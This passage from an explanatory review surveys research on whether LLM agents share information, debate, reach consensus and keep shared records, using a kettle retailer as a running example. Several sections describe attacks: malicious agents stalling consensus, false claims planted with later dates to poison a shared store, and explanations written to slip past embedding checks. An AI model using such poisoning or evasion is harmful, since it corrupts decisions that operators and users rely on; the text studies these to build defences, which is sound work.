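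The gains look larger than they would on the whole benchmark because ordinary discussion did unusually badly in this comparison. GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% here, compared with 32% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks. The improvement is still large when measured from 32%.

Forced disclosure is easy when each agent has eight short facts. An agent that has read a hundred web pages can't paste them all into a channel, and the others couldn't usefully read them. Exchange-then-decide is more practical because each agent passes on at most four facts in total, and nobody needs to know in advance which facts are missing. But agents have to pick the right facts, which would be much harder with a hundred pages to choose from.

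Appointing a contrarian is less dependable. Telling one of the four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, which was already high, from 89% to 31%.

### Do stronger models share more?

Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, published in August 2026, used newer models than HiddenBench did. With each model, groups of four agents chose 400 times between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%.

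An option needed a majority, three of the four votes, to win. If all four agents had tossed coins, the right option would have won 31% of the time. Most of these models therefore did about as well as guessing, or worse, although their groups held every fact they needed.

Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67%, but groups of the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 39%, while groups of GPT-5 versions did little better than those of GPT-4.1 Mini. Discussion made no difference for groups of GPT-5 Nano.

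The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic compared models from one company, which were presumably trained in more similar ways. Li and colleagues compared models from four companies, and differences in training could easily hide an effect of ability. The pattern in Anthropic's results also comes mostly from one model, Mythos 5, which was far ahead of the rest. Its lead could equally reflect a skill that appears only above some level of ability or something particular to its training. Anthropic doesn't say which.

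A later rerun of HiddenBench offers some support for both sides. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Size helped within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, where groups of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 9% after ordinary discussion and groups of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 28%. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, got 95% of the tasks right when given all the facts and only 43% in groups. Groups can therefore fail at tasks their members could solve with all the facts, and the use of older models doesn't fully explain these failures.

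Running Mythos 5 on HiddenBench and Gemini on Anthropic's tasks would be the cleanest way to settle this. Until someone does, a retailer shouldn't assume that its agents will share important information just because each one does its job well.

### Silo-Bench: agents that share and still get it wrong

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, put the failure in a different place. In their view, agents are good at exchanging information and bad at combining it. They gave groups of 2 to 100 agents one slice each of a data set and 30 kinds of task, in three levels of difficulty:

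- In the easiest tasks, someone has to combine one result from each agent, for example to find the largest number.
- In the middle level, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours, as when computing a running total.
- In the hardest, any agent may need data from any other, as when sorting the whole list.

Across the study's 1,620 runs, the average success rate was 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 17% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The tasks themselves were difficult, so a single agent with all the data is a fairer baseline. For GPT-OSS-120B in groups of ten, splitting the data cut success from 77% to 51% on the easiest tasks and from 60% to 9% on the hardest.

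The agents often organised themselves sensibly. For example, when they had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all messages to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. They tended to get close to the right answer without reaching it. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% on a measure that accepts near misses and 62% on exact answers.

Liu, Yang and colleagues infer from this gap that the agents had nearly all the information and failed to put it together. But an agent can also be slightly off because it never received one slice of the data. Their classification of faults in about 300 runs, just over half of which succeeded, is more informative. A run could have more than one fault.

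| Fault | Share of all classified runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submitted too early | 37.2% | One agent had heard from 28 of 100 agents and answered 208 instead of 114 |
| Agents submitted different answers | 29.9% | 100 agents gave 12 different checksums |
| An agent had all the data and miscalculated | 28.6% | An agent answered 619 instead of 620 |

Only the last row clearly describes a failure to combine information. The most common fault, answering before all the information had arrived, is a failure to collect it. If none of the successful runs had this fault, it occurred in about three quarters of the unsuccessful ones. Like the claim that no supplier exists, a total isn't final until the last report arrives.

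So the two benchmarks' results differ less than their headline claims do. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from which step is hard in each. In Silo-Bench, every agent knows the task and that the others hold the rest of the data, so it's obvious what to share. Combining the data can take a long calculation, which an agent could often hand to a short program. In HiddenBench, combining the facts takes a sentence or two, but no agent knows that it has anything the others lack.

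The kettle case is closer to HiddenBench, because its two facts are easy to combine once somebody mentions them. A retailer adding up sales from 50 shops would have Silo-Bench's problem instead.

### One informant who lies

Anthropic's second test shows the risk of making agents more trusting so that they give more weight to what a single colleague knows. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts. Their reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but a false report would sooner or later contradict a true one.

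Anthropic compared the agents with two simple rules. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout completely once it had contradicted two others. Newer models did better than older models relative to these rules. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing the correct route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' rate fell to 62%.

In the hidden-profile test, the group has to believe one agent whose fact contradicts what everyone else thinks, while in the scout test, the listener has to stop believing one informant whose reports contradict the others. Telling agents to trust their colleagues more would help with the first test and hurt with the second, and telling them to be more sceptical would do the reverse. Anthropic argues that raising or lowering an agent's overall level of trust therefore can't solve both problems.

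That is a limitation of blanket instructions more than of the models, since Mythos 5 did best on both tests. An agent needs a reason to treat the two cases differently. Anthropic notes that people have institutions for this, such as courts, which discount witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and reputation, which discourages lying. Agents usually have no reputation and no colleague who remembers them.

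Checking the source would often be better still. If the stock agent reports that the kettles are gone, the pricing agent can query the database instead of judging how honest the stock agent is. Agents couldn't do this in the scout test, and those in the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues never did.

### Software that shows agents where they differ

Agents do much better once something points out the disagreement. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs in which a planner sets short-term goals and an actor carries them out, mostly in simple grid games. Both get the same picture of the board, so any difference comes from how they read it. In one example, the planner's goal is to push a box right and then up. The actor reads the box above as one column further over, pushes right twice and gets everything stuck.

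The researchers had both agents fill in the same short form about the state of the game, and a program compared the forms whenever control passed from one agent to the other. The forms differed at 26.5% of these handovers when both agents were Claude Opus 5, and at 41.6% when both were GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agents received text instead of screenshots, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%. Much, but not all, of the disagreement therefore came from misreading the screenshots.

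At least one mismatch occurred in 85% of failed runs, but this is weak evidence that mismatches caused the failures, because mismatches were so common. If each handover has an independent 26.5% chance of producing a mismatch, 84% of runs with six handovers will contain at least one, whether they succeed or fail.

The intervention experiments are more convincing. When the planner's goal was impossible, a GPT-5.6 Sol actor handed the problem back 0.4% of the time, compared with 94.5% when it was given the relevant facts about the board. Irrelevant text and randomly filled forms made no difference.

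Giving agents correct facts makes them better informed as well as more consistent, so it doesn't show that comparing what they know is enough to resolve their differences. The method that Li, Zhang and colleagues propose tests this without adding outside information. When the forms differ, the software pauses the game and shows both agents which entries conflict. They look again, discuss the conflict and revise their forms. The software checks the forms after each exchange, and play resumes when the forms match or the agents run out of turns.

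This raised the success rate from 38.6% to 54.4% in MiniGrid, a set of games, with GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and the related Terra model as actor. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, four pairs of models gained between 4 and 12 percentage points. On desktop computer tasks, the gain was only about one point.

Agents resolved far more disagreements when both could revise their readings. In Sokoban, the Sol and Terra pair resolved 98.0% of disagreements when the software named the conflicting entries to both, 90.8% when it didn't name them, and 37.7% when only the actor could revise its reading. Two agents can still settle on the same wrong reading. Someone also has to design the form, which is easy for a board game or a stock level and much harder for a market report.

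Babu and colleagues went further and let software run the conversation. After every message, each agent states its probabilities for the possible answers. From these and the transcript, the software calculates six numbers, including how much the agents disagree, how repetitive the last message was and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence. It then chooses one of four moves:

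- challenge the leading answer
- ask an agent that disagrees to explain why
- ask for a fact that nobody has mentioned
- ask an agent that has said little for its most telling facts

The first two moves go to the agent whose opinion differs most from the group's, and the other two to the agent that has spoken least. On HiddenBench, this method raised average accuracy from 26% with ordinary turn-taking to 83%. The best version chose moves by simple fixed rules and slightly outperformed versions in which a trained network or a language model chose them. Performance fell most when the fourth move, which draws out quiet agents, was removed.

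The comparison may not be entirely fair. HiddenBench has 65 tasks, but every score with the controller is a multiple of 1/45, so those runs apparently left some tasks out. Even if the controller had failed on 20 missing tasks, it would still have averaged about 57%.

On 11 of the 12 models, the best controlled discussion also matched or beat agents that had all the facts from the start and did not discuss them. This suggests that hearing the evidence piece by piece can help a model take it in. The method needs a lot of computation, because before each real message the software tries out every possible move to see which would improve its six numbers most. Its statistical guarantee covers the choice of move, as judged by the software's own scoring, but not the correctness of the final answer.

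### Debate and correction

In a debate, agents answer the same question, usually from much the same material, and try to correct each other's mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer. The questions included medicine, finance and programming, and most of the models were small.

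Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates and had a problem with consensus, such as agreeing too soon, in 83.4%. The first figure is high almost by definition, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer hasn't recovered. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful, because the language model that labelled the faults was not told how each debate had ended.

| Fault | Successful debates | Failed debates |
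|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Agents in successful debates made as many ordinary mistakes as agents in unsuccessful ones, but their groups got past them. Debates often went wrong in the second round, just after the agents had first seen each other's answers. Once a group had agreed too early, its agents were 2.8 times as likely as those in comparable debates to ignore what a tool returned. This is especially worrying when agents have retrieved different information, because a tool result could have shown them that their beliefs were wrong.

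Giving agents access to retrieval helped more than any change to the group. On two sets of questions that require several facts, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly improve results. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often overruled a member who was right.

Agents' statements that they agree are poor evidence that they have found and settled a difference. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three agents debate 50 questions on political and social issues. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. But an agent's last answer was the same as its first 92% to 97% of the time.

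These questions had no correct answer, so sticking to an opinion wasn't a mistake. An agent might well react differently to a fact, such as news that the kettles are gone. Still, if the tone of the instructions determines how much agreement agents report, a retailer can't treat reported agreement as a sign that they have the same facts.

### The test that would settle it

The existing experiments each change several things at once. A better one would give the same groups the same tasks in four versions, varying two things separately: whether the agents know that they have different information, and whether combining it takes a sentence or a long calculation. Each version would run in three ways, with accuracy *D* for ordinary discussion, *F* for forced disclosure and *S* for a single agent that has everything. Then

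*S* − *D* = (*F* − *D*) + (*S* − *F*)

Groups of agents can lose accuracy because nobody mentions some of the facts, or because the agents fail to reach the right joint answer even when every fact is in the conversation. For GPT-4.1 on the 18 HiddenBench tasks, unmentioned facts accounted for a loss of 89 percentage points, so the second kind of loss could only be small.

The models should be current and come from several companies, with enough at each level of ability to tell a trend from an outlier. The agents should find their own facts, as real agents do, in sources that change during the task, and they should be able to look things up again. In some runs, one agent's lone report should be false, so that agents don't benefit from believing every report. In others, the agents should have nothing to reconcile, to measure how much time they waste looking for differences.

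If *D* came close to *S* in all four versions, the retailer could put its agents in a shared channel and leave out most of the machinery. If *F* came close but *D* did not, software should give the agents the facts, in line with the first two views. If *S* stayed well ahead of even *F*, the retailer would do better to collect the facts from all its agents and let one of them decide.

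## Can language-model agents reach agreement, or must software enforce it?

Agents that cannot work out the right answer together might still manage to act on the same answer. If the retailer's agents all use one stock figure, the discount email and the product page will at least not contradict each other. Computer scientists call a procedure for settling on one value consensus. Slides from the University of Rochester, *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, list what it has to guarantee:

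- Agreement: all participants that work correctly decide on the same value.
- Validity: a participant that works correctly proposed that value.
- Termination: every participant that works correctly decides in the end.

Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. Agents that always choose "no discount", regardless of the proposals, agree and finish, but nobody may have wanted that choice. Agents that each keep their own proposal finish with valid values that differ. Agents that never decide cannot contradict each other or choose an invalid value, but they never finish.

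### Why three agents cannot cope with one fault

A participant with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including telling different participants different things. The name comes from a story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) about an army in which some generals are traitors. A system of three processors can't tolerate one faulty processor, although people generally assumed it could before their work, according to a note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's earlier *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*.

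Suppose the stock agent sends the pricing agent and the purchasing agent an instruction, either "sell" or "stop", and the two recipients then tell each other what they received. One of the three agents may be faulty, and nobody knows which. All non-faulty agents must follow the same instruction, and if the stock agent is not faulty, they must follow the one it sent.

| Faulty agent | The pricing agent hears from the stock agent | The pricing agent hears from the purchasing agent |
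|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | "Sell" | "I was told to stop" (false) |
| Stock | "Sell" | "I was told to stop" (true) |

The pricing agent gets the same messages whether the purchasing agent or the stock agent is faulty. If the purchasing agent is faulty, the pricing agent has to sell, because the stock agent really did send "sell" to both of the others. Because it can't tell the cases apart, the pricing agent also sells if the stock agent is faulty. But in that case the purchasing agent has received "stop" directly and hears about "sell" only from the pricing agent, so by the same reasoning it has to stop. The two working agents then do opposite things. Further messages don't help, because a faulty agent can keep them consistent with what it sent before.

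Adding a fourth agent, in charge of deliveries, solves the problem. The stock agent sends its instruction to the other three. Each of them passes on what it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it has.

| Faulty agent | What the stock agent sends | What each working receiver ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | "Sell" to all three | Sell, sell, and a false "stop" from the delivery agent |
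| Stock | "Sell" to pricing and purchasing, "stop" to delivery | Sell, sell, stop |

The working receivers all sell in both cases. When the stock agent is faulty, they cannot know what it meant, but they all have the same three versions, so they reach the same result.

In general, *n* participants can tolerate *f* Byzantine faults only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Six agents cannot tolerate two faults, because three computers cannot tolerate one. If six agents could tolerate two faults, three computers could tolerate one by running two agents each. A faulty computer would spoil at most two agents, and the other four would still agree. Seven agents can tolerate two faults, but the method takes three rounds, with up to 120 messages in the last.

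Digital signatures remove the limit on how many agents may be faulty. A faulty purchasing agent cannot forge a signed "stop" from the stock agent, and if a faulty stock agent signs both "sell" and "stop", the other two agents can detect this by comparing messages. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so a signed stock figure may still be outdated.

### No guaranteed decision without a clock

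Consensus is hard even if no participant lies. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) assumed that every message eventually arrives and that at most one participant stops without warning. They set no limit on how long a message or calculation may take and gave participants no clock, so a stopped participant looks the same as a slow one. They proved that under these conditions no procedure with fixed rules can guarantee a decision.

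Their argument shows that an unlucky order of events can keep the outcome open forever:

1. Some starting position can end either way. Take three participants that each vote 0 or 1, and change one vote at a time: 000, 100, 110, 111. The first position has to end in 0 and the last in 1. If every position had only one possible outcome, two neighbours in this row would have different outcomes, although they differ in only one participant's vote. But that participant might stop before it sends anything. The others could not then tell the two positions apart and would decide the same in both.
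2. While the outcome is open, any waiting message can arrive in an order of events that leaves the outcome open. Otherwise the outcome would hang on one participant's next step. If that participant stopped at that moment, the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step.
3. Repeating the second step delivers every message and never produces a decision.

Such bad luck may be very rare. Fischer and colleagues wrote that the problem may still be solvable in practice, but their result means that designers need realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker guarantee, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

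### How Paxos and Raft live with this

Practical systems guarantee that they will never settle on two different values, but they may sometimes take a long time to settle on one. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) explains the best-known method, which assumes that servers may crash and messages may get lost, but that no server sends false information.

1. A proposer picks a number higher than any it has used and sends it to a majority of the servers. Each server promises to ignore lower-numbered proposals from then on, and reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any.
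2. Once a majority has replied, the proposer sends out a value. If any server reported a proposal, the proposer has to use the value from the highest-numbered one. Only if none did may it choose its own. The servers accept unless they have since promised to wait for a higher number.

A value wins when a majority of servers has accepted it under the same proposal number. Suppose there are three servers, and A and B accept "10% discount" as proposal 1. Another proposer wants "no discount" and sends number 2 to B and C. B reports that it has already accepted the 10% discount, so the second proposer has to propose that too. Any two majorities share at least one server, so a later proposer always learns of a value that has already won.

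Two proposers can still block each other indefinitely, each picking a higher number just before the other's value goes through. Fischer and colleagues proved this kind of endless indecision unavoidable. Paxos avoids it by having one leader make all the proposals, and the servers need either random choices or a clock to pick a leader reliably. If they accidentally pick two leaders, progress may stop, but the servers still cannot choose two values.

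*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, in which servers elect a leader by majority vote. The leader regularly signals that it is still running. A server that hears nothing for a random time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, stands for election. Because the times are random, usually only one server stands. Raft needs only a majority, so a group of five servers keeps working if any two fail.

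Language models would make poor Raft servers. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed three models on problems from a mathematics competition. On average, the fastest model in a round answered in 5.8 seconds and the slowest in 371 seconds, and the slowest model varied between rounds. A time limit short enough to catch a crashed agent quickly would often cut off one that was still working. Raft also relies on servers getting the same results when they carry out the same commands in the same order, and language models often don't.

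### One value, but not necessarily a true one

None of these guarantees ensures that the agreed value is correct. In Paxos, the servers agree on a single agent's wrong figure if it reaches a majority of them first. The Byzantine procedure offers little more protection against a bad source. If four of five agents have read the same outdated wiki page, a majority vote settles on the page's error, even though every agent followed the procedure. Counting those four as faulty doesn't help, because five agents can tolerate only one fault. The rule *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 is most useful when agents fail independently. Agents that share a source, or a model with the same weakness, can all fail at once, and adding more of them raises *f* along with *n*.

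Lamport and colleagues noticed that even a source that works correctly can give processors different values. If two processors read a clock just as it ticks, one may get the old time and the other the new. They recommend that the processors exchange their readings and all take the median, which lies within the range of values the source supplied.

Taking the median would have hurt the kettle retailer. If the three agents compared stock figures at 9:31, pricing and purchasing would each have 40 and the stock agent would have 0, so the median would be 40. The stock agent, the only one with a current figure, would accept 40 and reopen the product page. Taking the latest reading would work better, but only if every reading has a timestamp, and somebody has to choose the rule before the agents start.

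### Sixteen small models and one number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach consensus by conversation. It gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a task with nothing at stake. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposed a number with a public reason, saw the others' proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

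In 600 runs without any malicious agents, groups succeeded 41.6% of the time.

| Valid consensus, no malicious agents | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters) | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 15.8% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions mention possible malicious agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions do not mention them | 75.4% |

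Warning agents in their instructions about malicious peers can make agreement harder. No agents were malicious in either of the last two rows, but mentioning malicious agents lowered the success rate by 16 points. Groups without the warning also converged in about half the time.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on the larger model. Even one did great damage, mostly by making the groups run out of time and hardly ever by steering them to a bad number. For many purposes, running out of time is better than agreeing on a bad number, because software can detect the timeout, hold the discount email and call a person. A delay can still do harm if kettles need reordering.

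The malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't send conflicting messages, the trick that defeats three participants. Real malicious agents might do more harm. On the other hand, both models are small and from the same family, and the gap between their results suggests that a much stronger model would do better.

When no agents are malicious, a very short program would win every run of the game by having each agent announce its starting number and then take the lowest one announced. The agents had no such rule. Their instructions told them to look at what most agents were proposing, but four random numbers between 0 and 50 are all different about 89% of the time, so the agents usually start with no majority to join. Each agent must then guess how the others will break the tie. Agents that know each other's rules avoid this problem, which is a point in favour of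 the second view.

### Trimming the extremes

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) compared results from a similar game with the guarantees of classical theory. The game had 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, along with malicious agents that pushed towards very high or very low numbers. By the rule *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, a suitable procedure can tolerate up to seven malicious agents. The prompted agents often failed with two, and sometimes with none. With six, they failed in every run, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

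Anand and Pappas then put a filter in front of each agent. Ordinary code sorts the incoming numbers and removes the *f* lowest and the *f* highest before the model sees them. With *f* = 1, the numbers 0, 12, 14, 15 and 50 become 12, 14 and 15. In one test they set *f* to 6, as a designer might if they knew only the maximum number of malicious agents to expect.

| Runs that ended in agreement, out of 10 | No malicious agents | 2 | 4 |
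|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Agents with the filter | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first column, where there were no malicious agents, the filter removed 12 of about 15 honest numbers. The model was left with a few from the middle, so the agreement came mostly from the code. The theory guarantees agreement only if a fixed formula then computes each agent's next number. Here the model chose that number, so the perfect scores are encouraging but not guaranteed. The malicious agents were also easy to filter out because they chose extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that one that stayed within the honest range could get past the filter.

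*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, another 2026 paper, adapts this family of filters to teams of language models. In its method, the receiver of a message works out how much confidence to place in it, because a faulty sender could overstate its own confidence.

Such filters have a serious drawback when agents have retrieved different information. If six agents have an old stock figure of 40 and a seventh has just read 0, the filter removes the 0. A filter that discards a lone agent's lie also discards new information that only one agent has, and hidden-profile tasks depend on such information.

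### Stronger models and an easier task

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were among the best of their time. The agents worked in networks of 4, 8 or 16 and could message only their neighbours, for enough rounds that information could cross the network and return. In the consensus task, all the agents had to announce the same value, 0 or 1. In another task, they had to end up with exactly one leader, and in a third, they had to sort themselves into groups so that no two neighbours were in the same group.

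| Tasks solved | Same value | One leader | Different from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 69% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% | 14% |

The best models almost always reached consensus, but this task was far easier than the number game, which may explain the different result. It had two possible values instead of 51, no vote on when to stop, and no requirement that any agent had started with the chosen value. Copies of one model could succeed without talking if they all preferred 1. The last column supports this suspicion, since GPT-4.1 mini almost never managed the task in which agents have to differ.

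Large networks remained a problem, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost nothing in networks of 100 agents. Grötschla and colleagues read the conversations and found that agents sometimes agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling the others. Agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including mistakes.

All of these models are well over a year old. In Anthropic's tests of agents with conflicting orders, Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, which suggests that current models are much better at resolving conflicts by talking. But those runs gave three agents up to four hours, and neither number game used a frontier model, so nobody knows how reliably 16 current agents would agree on a number.

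### Agents propose, code decides

The retailer can let agents supply proposals and have ordinary code choose among them, whether or not the agents could reach agreement themselves. This is clearly better for a simple choice, such as which of two purchasing agents places the order. A database that accepts the first claim and rejects the second settles the choice in milliseconds, and mentioning malicious agents does not make it less reliable. A group of agents may fail to agree in 50 rounds.

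The choice is harder if discussion could improve the answer. Ruan and colleagues give the example of three agents that answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After reading each other's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, and 13 is correct. Paxos would have locked in 17, the first majority. In their system, Aegean, code collects the answers, shares them among the agents, and accepts one only when enough agents have given it for a set number of rounds in a row. If Aegean requires two agents to agree for two rounds, 17 never qualifies. Once the code accepts an answer, it cancels any agents still working. This made Aegean between 1.2 and 20 times as fast as existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

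Ruan and colleagues also prove that answers can only get better from one round to the next, but the proof relies on the doubtful assumption that an agent shown several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. In their test on competition problems, a weak model rose from 3% to 54.4% after seeing the work of a stronger model that had scored 70%, but the assumption would require it to reach at least 70%. Pitre and colleagues also found many debates in which a group overruled a member who was right. Code can guarantee that a given number of agents held an answer for a given time, but not that the discussion improved it.

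Software will also enforce a flawed rule. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports one in its own protocol. Eight honest agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim, and vote 5 to 3 that it is insufficient. Two malicious agents vote "support", which ties the vote at 5 to 5. The published rule breaks ties in favour of "support", so the protocol issues a valid certificate for the honest minority's view, even though two faulty agents out of ten is well within the Byzantine limit. The fix took four lines of code.

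Language models can help write and check the software that enforces agreement. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a library of known techniques, a framework for the program and tools for computer-checked proofs. The agents designed, built and verified a new consensus protocol in about 24 hours for about $199. Averaged over six deployments, its mean response time was 12% shorter than the fastest existing protocol's when half of the requests were writes, and 33% shorter when 5% were. The same tools uncovered four previously unknown safety flaws in published protocols.

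The proof covers only safety, such as never giving contradictory results. It does not show that every request eventually gets an answer. A coding agent without the special tools achieved little, and several of its versions stopped working even though a majority of the servers were still running. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that human experts are still necessary. Even so, language models that have trouble agreeing on a number in conversation can write a program once that does it reliably, and ordinary software can then run it.

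### When two wordings mean the same thing

Consensus code compares values symbol by symbol. It treats "40 units" and "forty kettles" as different, and it treats two reports of "40 units" as the same even if one agent means kettles and the other means cartons. A person or a program has to decide which reports mean the same thing before the code counts the votes.

Aegean compares agents' answers using exact matches, a language model as judge, or embeddings. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers that defines a direction, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar directions. Xu and colleagues measured how well embeddings work when agents explain a verdict in their own words. They accepted explanations within 37 degrees of a central one, but one in ten honest explanations was more than 57 degrees away, and 90% of the malicious ones written to evade the check fell inside the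 limit. Honest agents with the same evidence differed from each other more than attackers needed to differ from them. When both methods wrongly rejected 5% of honest explanations, a simple comparison of wording caught between 38% and 80% of attacks, while embeddings caught at most 8%.

A stricter output format helped most. It reduced the spread among honest agents about twentyfold but didn't change the spread among attacks, so the two became easier to tell apart. The retailer could have its agents report a product code, a number, a unit and the time of reading instead of a sentence. Code can then compare the entries exactly and distinguish 40 kettles from 40 cartons. A reason for choosing one supplier over another is harder to put in this form.

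In those cases, a language model can judge whether two statements mean the same thing. But if each agent asks a model separately, they may get different rulings and have a new disagreement to settle, so the software should ask once and send the ruling to every agent. If the ruling is wrong, the agents will at least share the same error, and a person who notices it will have only one ruling to correct.

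## What should a shared record contain, and who should keep it?

Software that picks one value for all the agents must store the claims it picks from. A shared record is a store of facts that several agents read from and write to, such as the retailer's warehouse database or a common set of notes. If one entry lists 40 kettles in stock and another lists 0, the store can resolve the contradiction and return one figure, or it can return both and let the agents choose.

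The main argument for settling conflicts, from Margalit and colleagues, is that an agent that retrieves two incompatible facts has no principled way to choose between them. The argument for showing both facts is that a store can often use only dates or scores to choose, while the agents can reason about the evidence.

### DebateGraph: one claim or all of them

*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a system called DebateGraph. Software extracted facts from long conversations into a shared store, which three agents used to answer questions about those conversations. They debated for two rounds, and then a judge wrote the answer.

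For each of 122 questions, the researchers planted a false claim that contradicted the right answer. They gave it a date 30 days later, so that a store that favored the newest entry would select it. One version of the store returned only the top-ranked claim. The other returned all the conflicting claims in ranked order, each with its author, its trust score and how much evidence supported it.

The study scored answers by F1, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of words in the agents' answer that belong to the right answer. Recall, *R*, is the share of words in the right answer that the agents gave. Then

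F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

If the right answer is "7 May 2023" and the agents say "May 2023", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. F1 therefore gives partly right answers some credit, so it is not the share of questions answered correctly.

Showing all the conflicting claims increased F1 from 0.116 to 0.456. The agents gave the planted answer to 7 questions instead of 22 and used about the same number of tokens.

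This was one of five mechanisms that Khan and colleagues tested separately over 39 runs, and the only one that clearly helped.

| Mechanism | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| Show agents all the conflicting claims | +0.340 |
| Store extracted facts in a network instead of searching the original text | −0.150 |
| Screen new entries with a trust score | −0.075 |
| Choose a search method for each question | No clear gain over always searching the text; using provenance to choose cost 0.096 |
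| Give all agents the same fixed version of the store during each round | No benefit |

The trust score failed because it favoured entries about people and things already in the store. The researchers had built the planted lies from existing entries, so every lie met that test, but only 53% of the right answers did. An attacker who knows what is in a store can therefore make a lie look more familiar than the truth. The screen rejected 3 entries and marked existing entries, some of them true, as out of date 123 times.

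Showing conflicts produced a large gain partly because the alternative was weak. The store ranked claims mainly by date, which made it vulnerable to the planted dates. The gain would have been smaller against a store that ranked claims by better evidence. The conflicts also always concerned the fact the agents were asked about, so showing them probably helped the agents find the answer.

The effect also depends on whether the store finds the conflict. In the first runs, it checked only 40 facts per question, which left out most of the planted lies, and the gain on questions with a planted lie was 0.084. All the runs used one model, gpt-oss-120b. Giving the agents the whole conversation still worked best, but it cost about 13 times as much.

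### When settling works

A shared record that shows conflicting facts does not always lead to better answers. In *StateFuse*, Volkov, Li and Luo (2026) tested several kinds of store on 282 questions with conflicting facts, and accuracy was 97.5% with each. The newest fact was often the right one, so a store that kept only the latest entry did as well as the others. When the software gave no answer in close cases, accuracy fell to 64.9%.

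In a simulated task where every agent could make the same number of checks, agents whose store had already settled the conflict took a confident wrong action 40% of the time. Agents that could see the conflict never did, because the conflict gave them a reason to check.

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong result for settling conflicts in a shared record. On 75 questions with conflicting sources, 97% of answers were correct with its shared store, compared with 63% for a single agent that read all the evidence and 61% for the best way of combining several agents' answers. The store first applied simple rules and used a language model to compare the evidence only where the rules could not decide. It also kept the losing claim, labelled as contested or superseded.

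These results are reasons not to settle disputes by date alone when anyone can write to the store, and not to delete the losing entry. They don't show that every agent should see every dispute. A store that compares evidence well can save each agent from repeating the comparison, as long as an agent about to do something irreversible can find out that a dispute existed.

### An agent for each document

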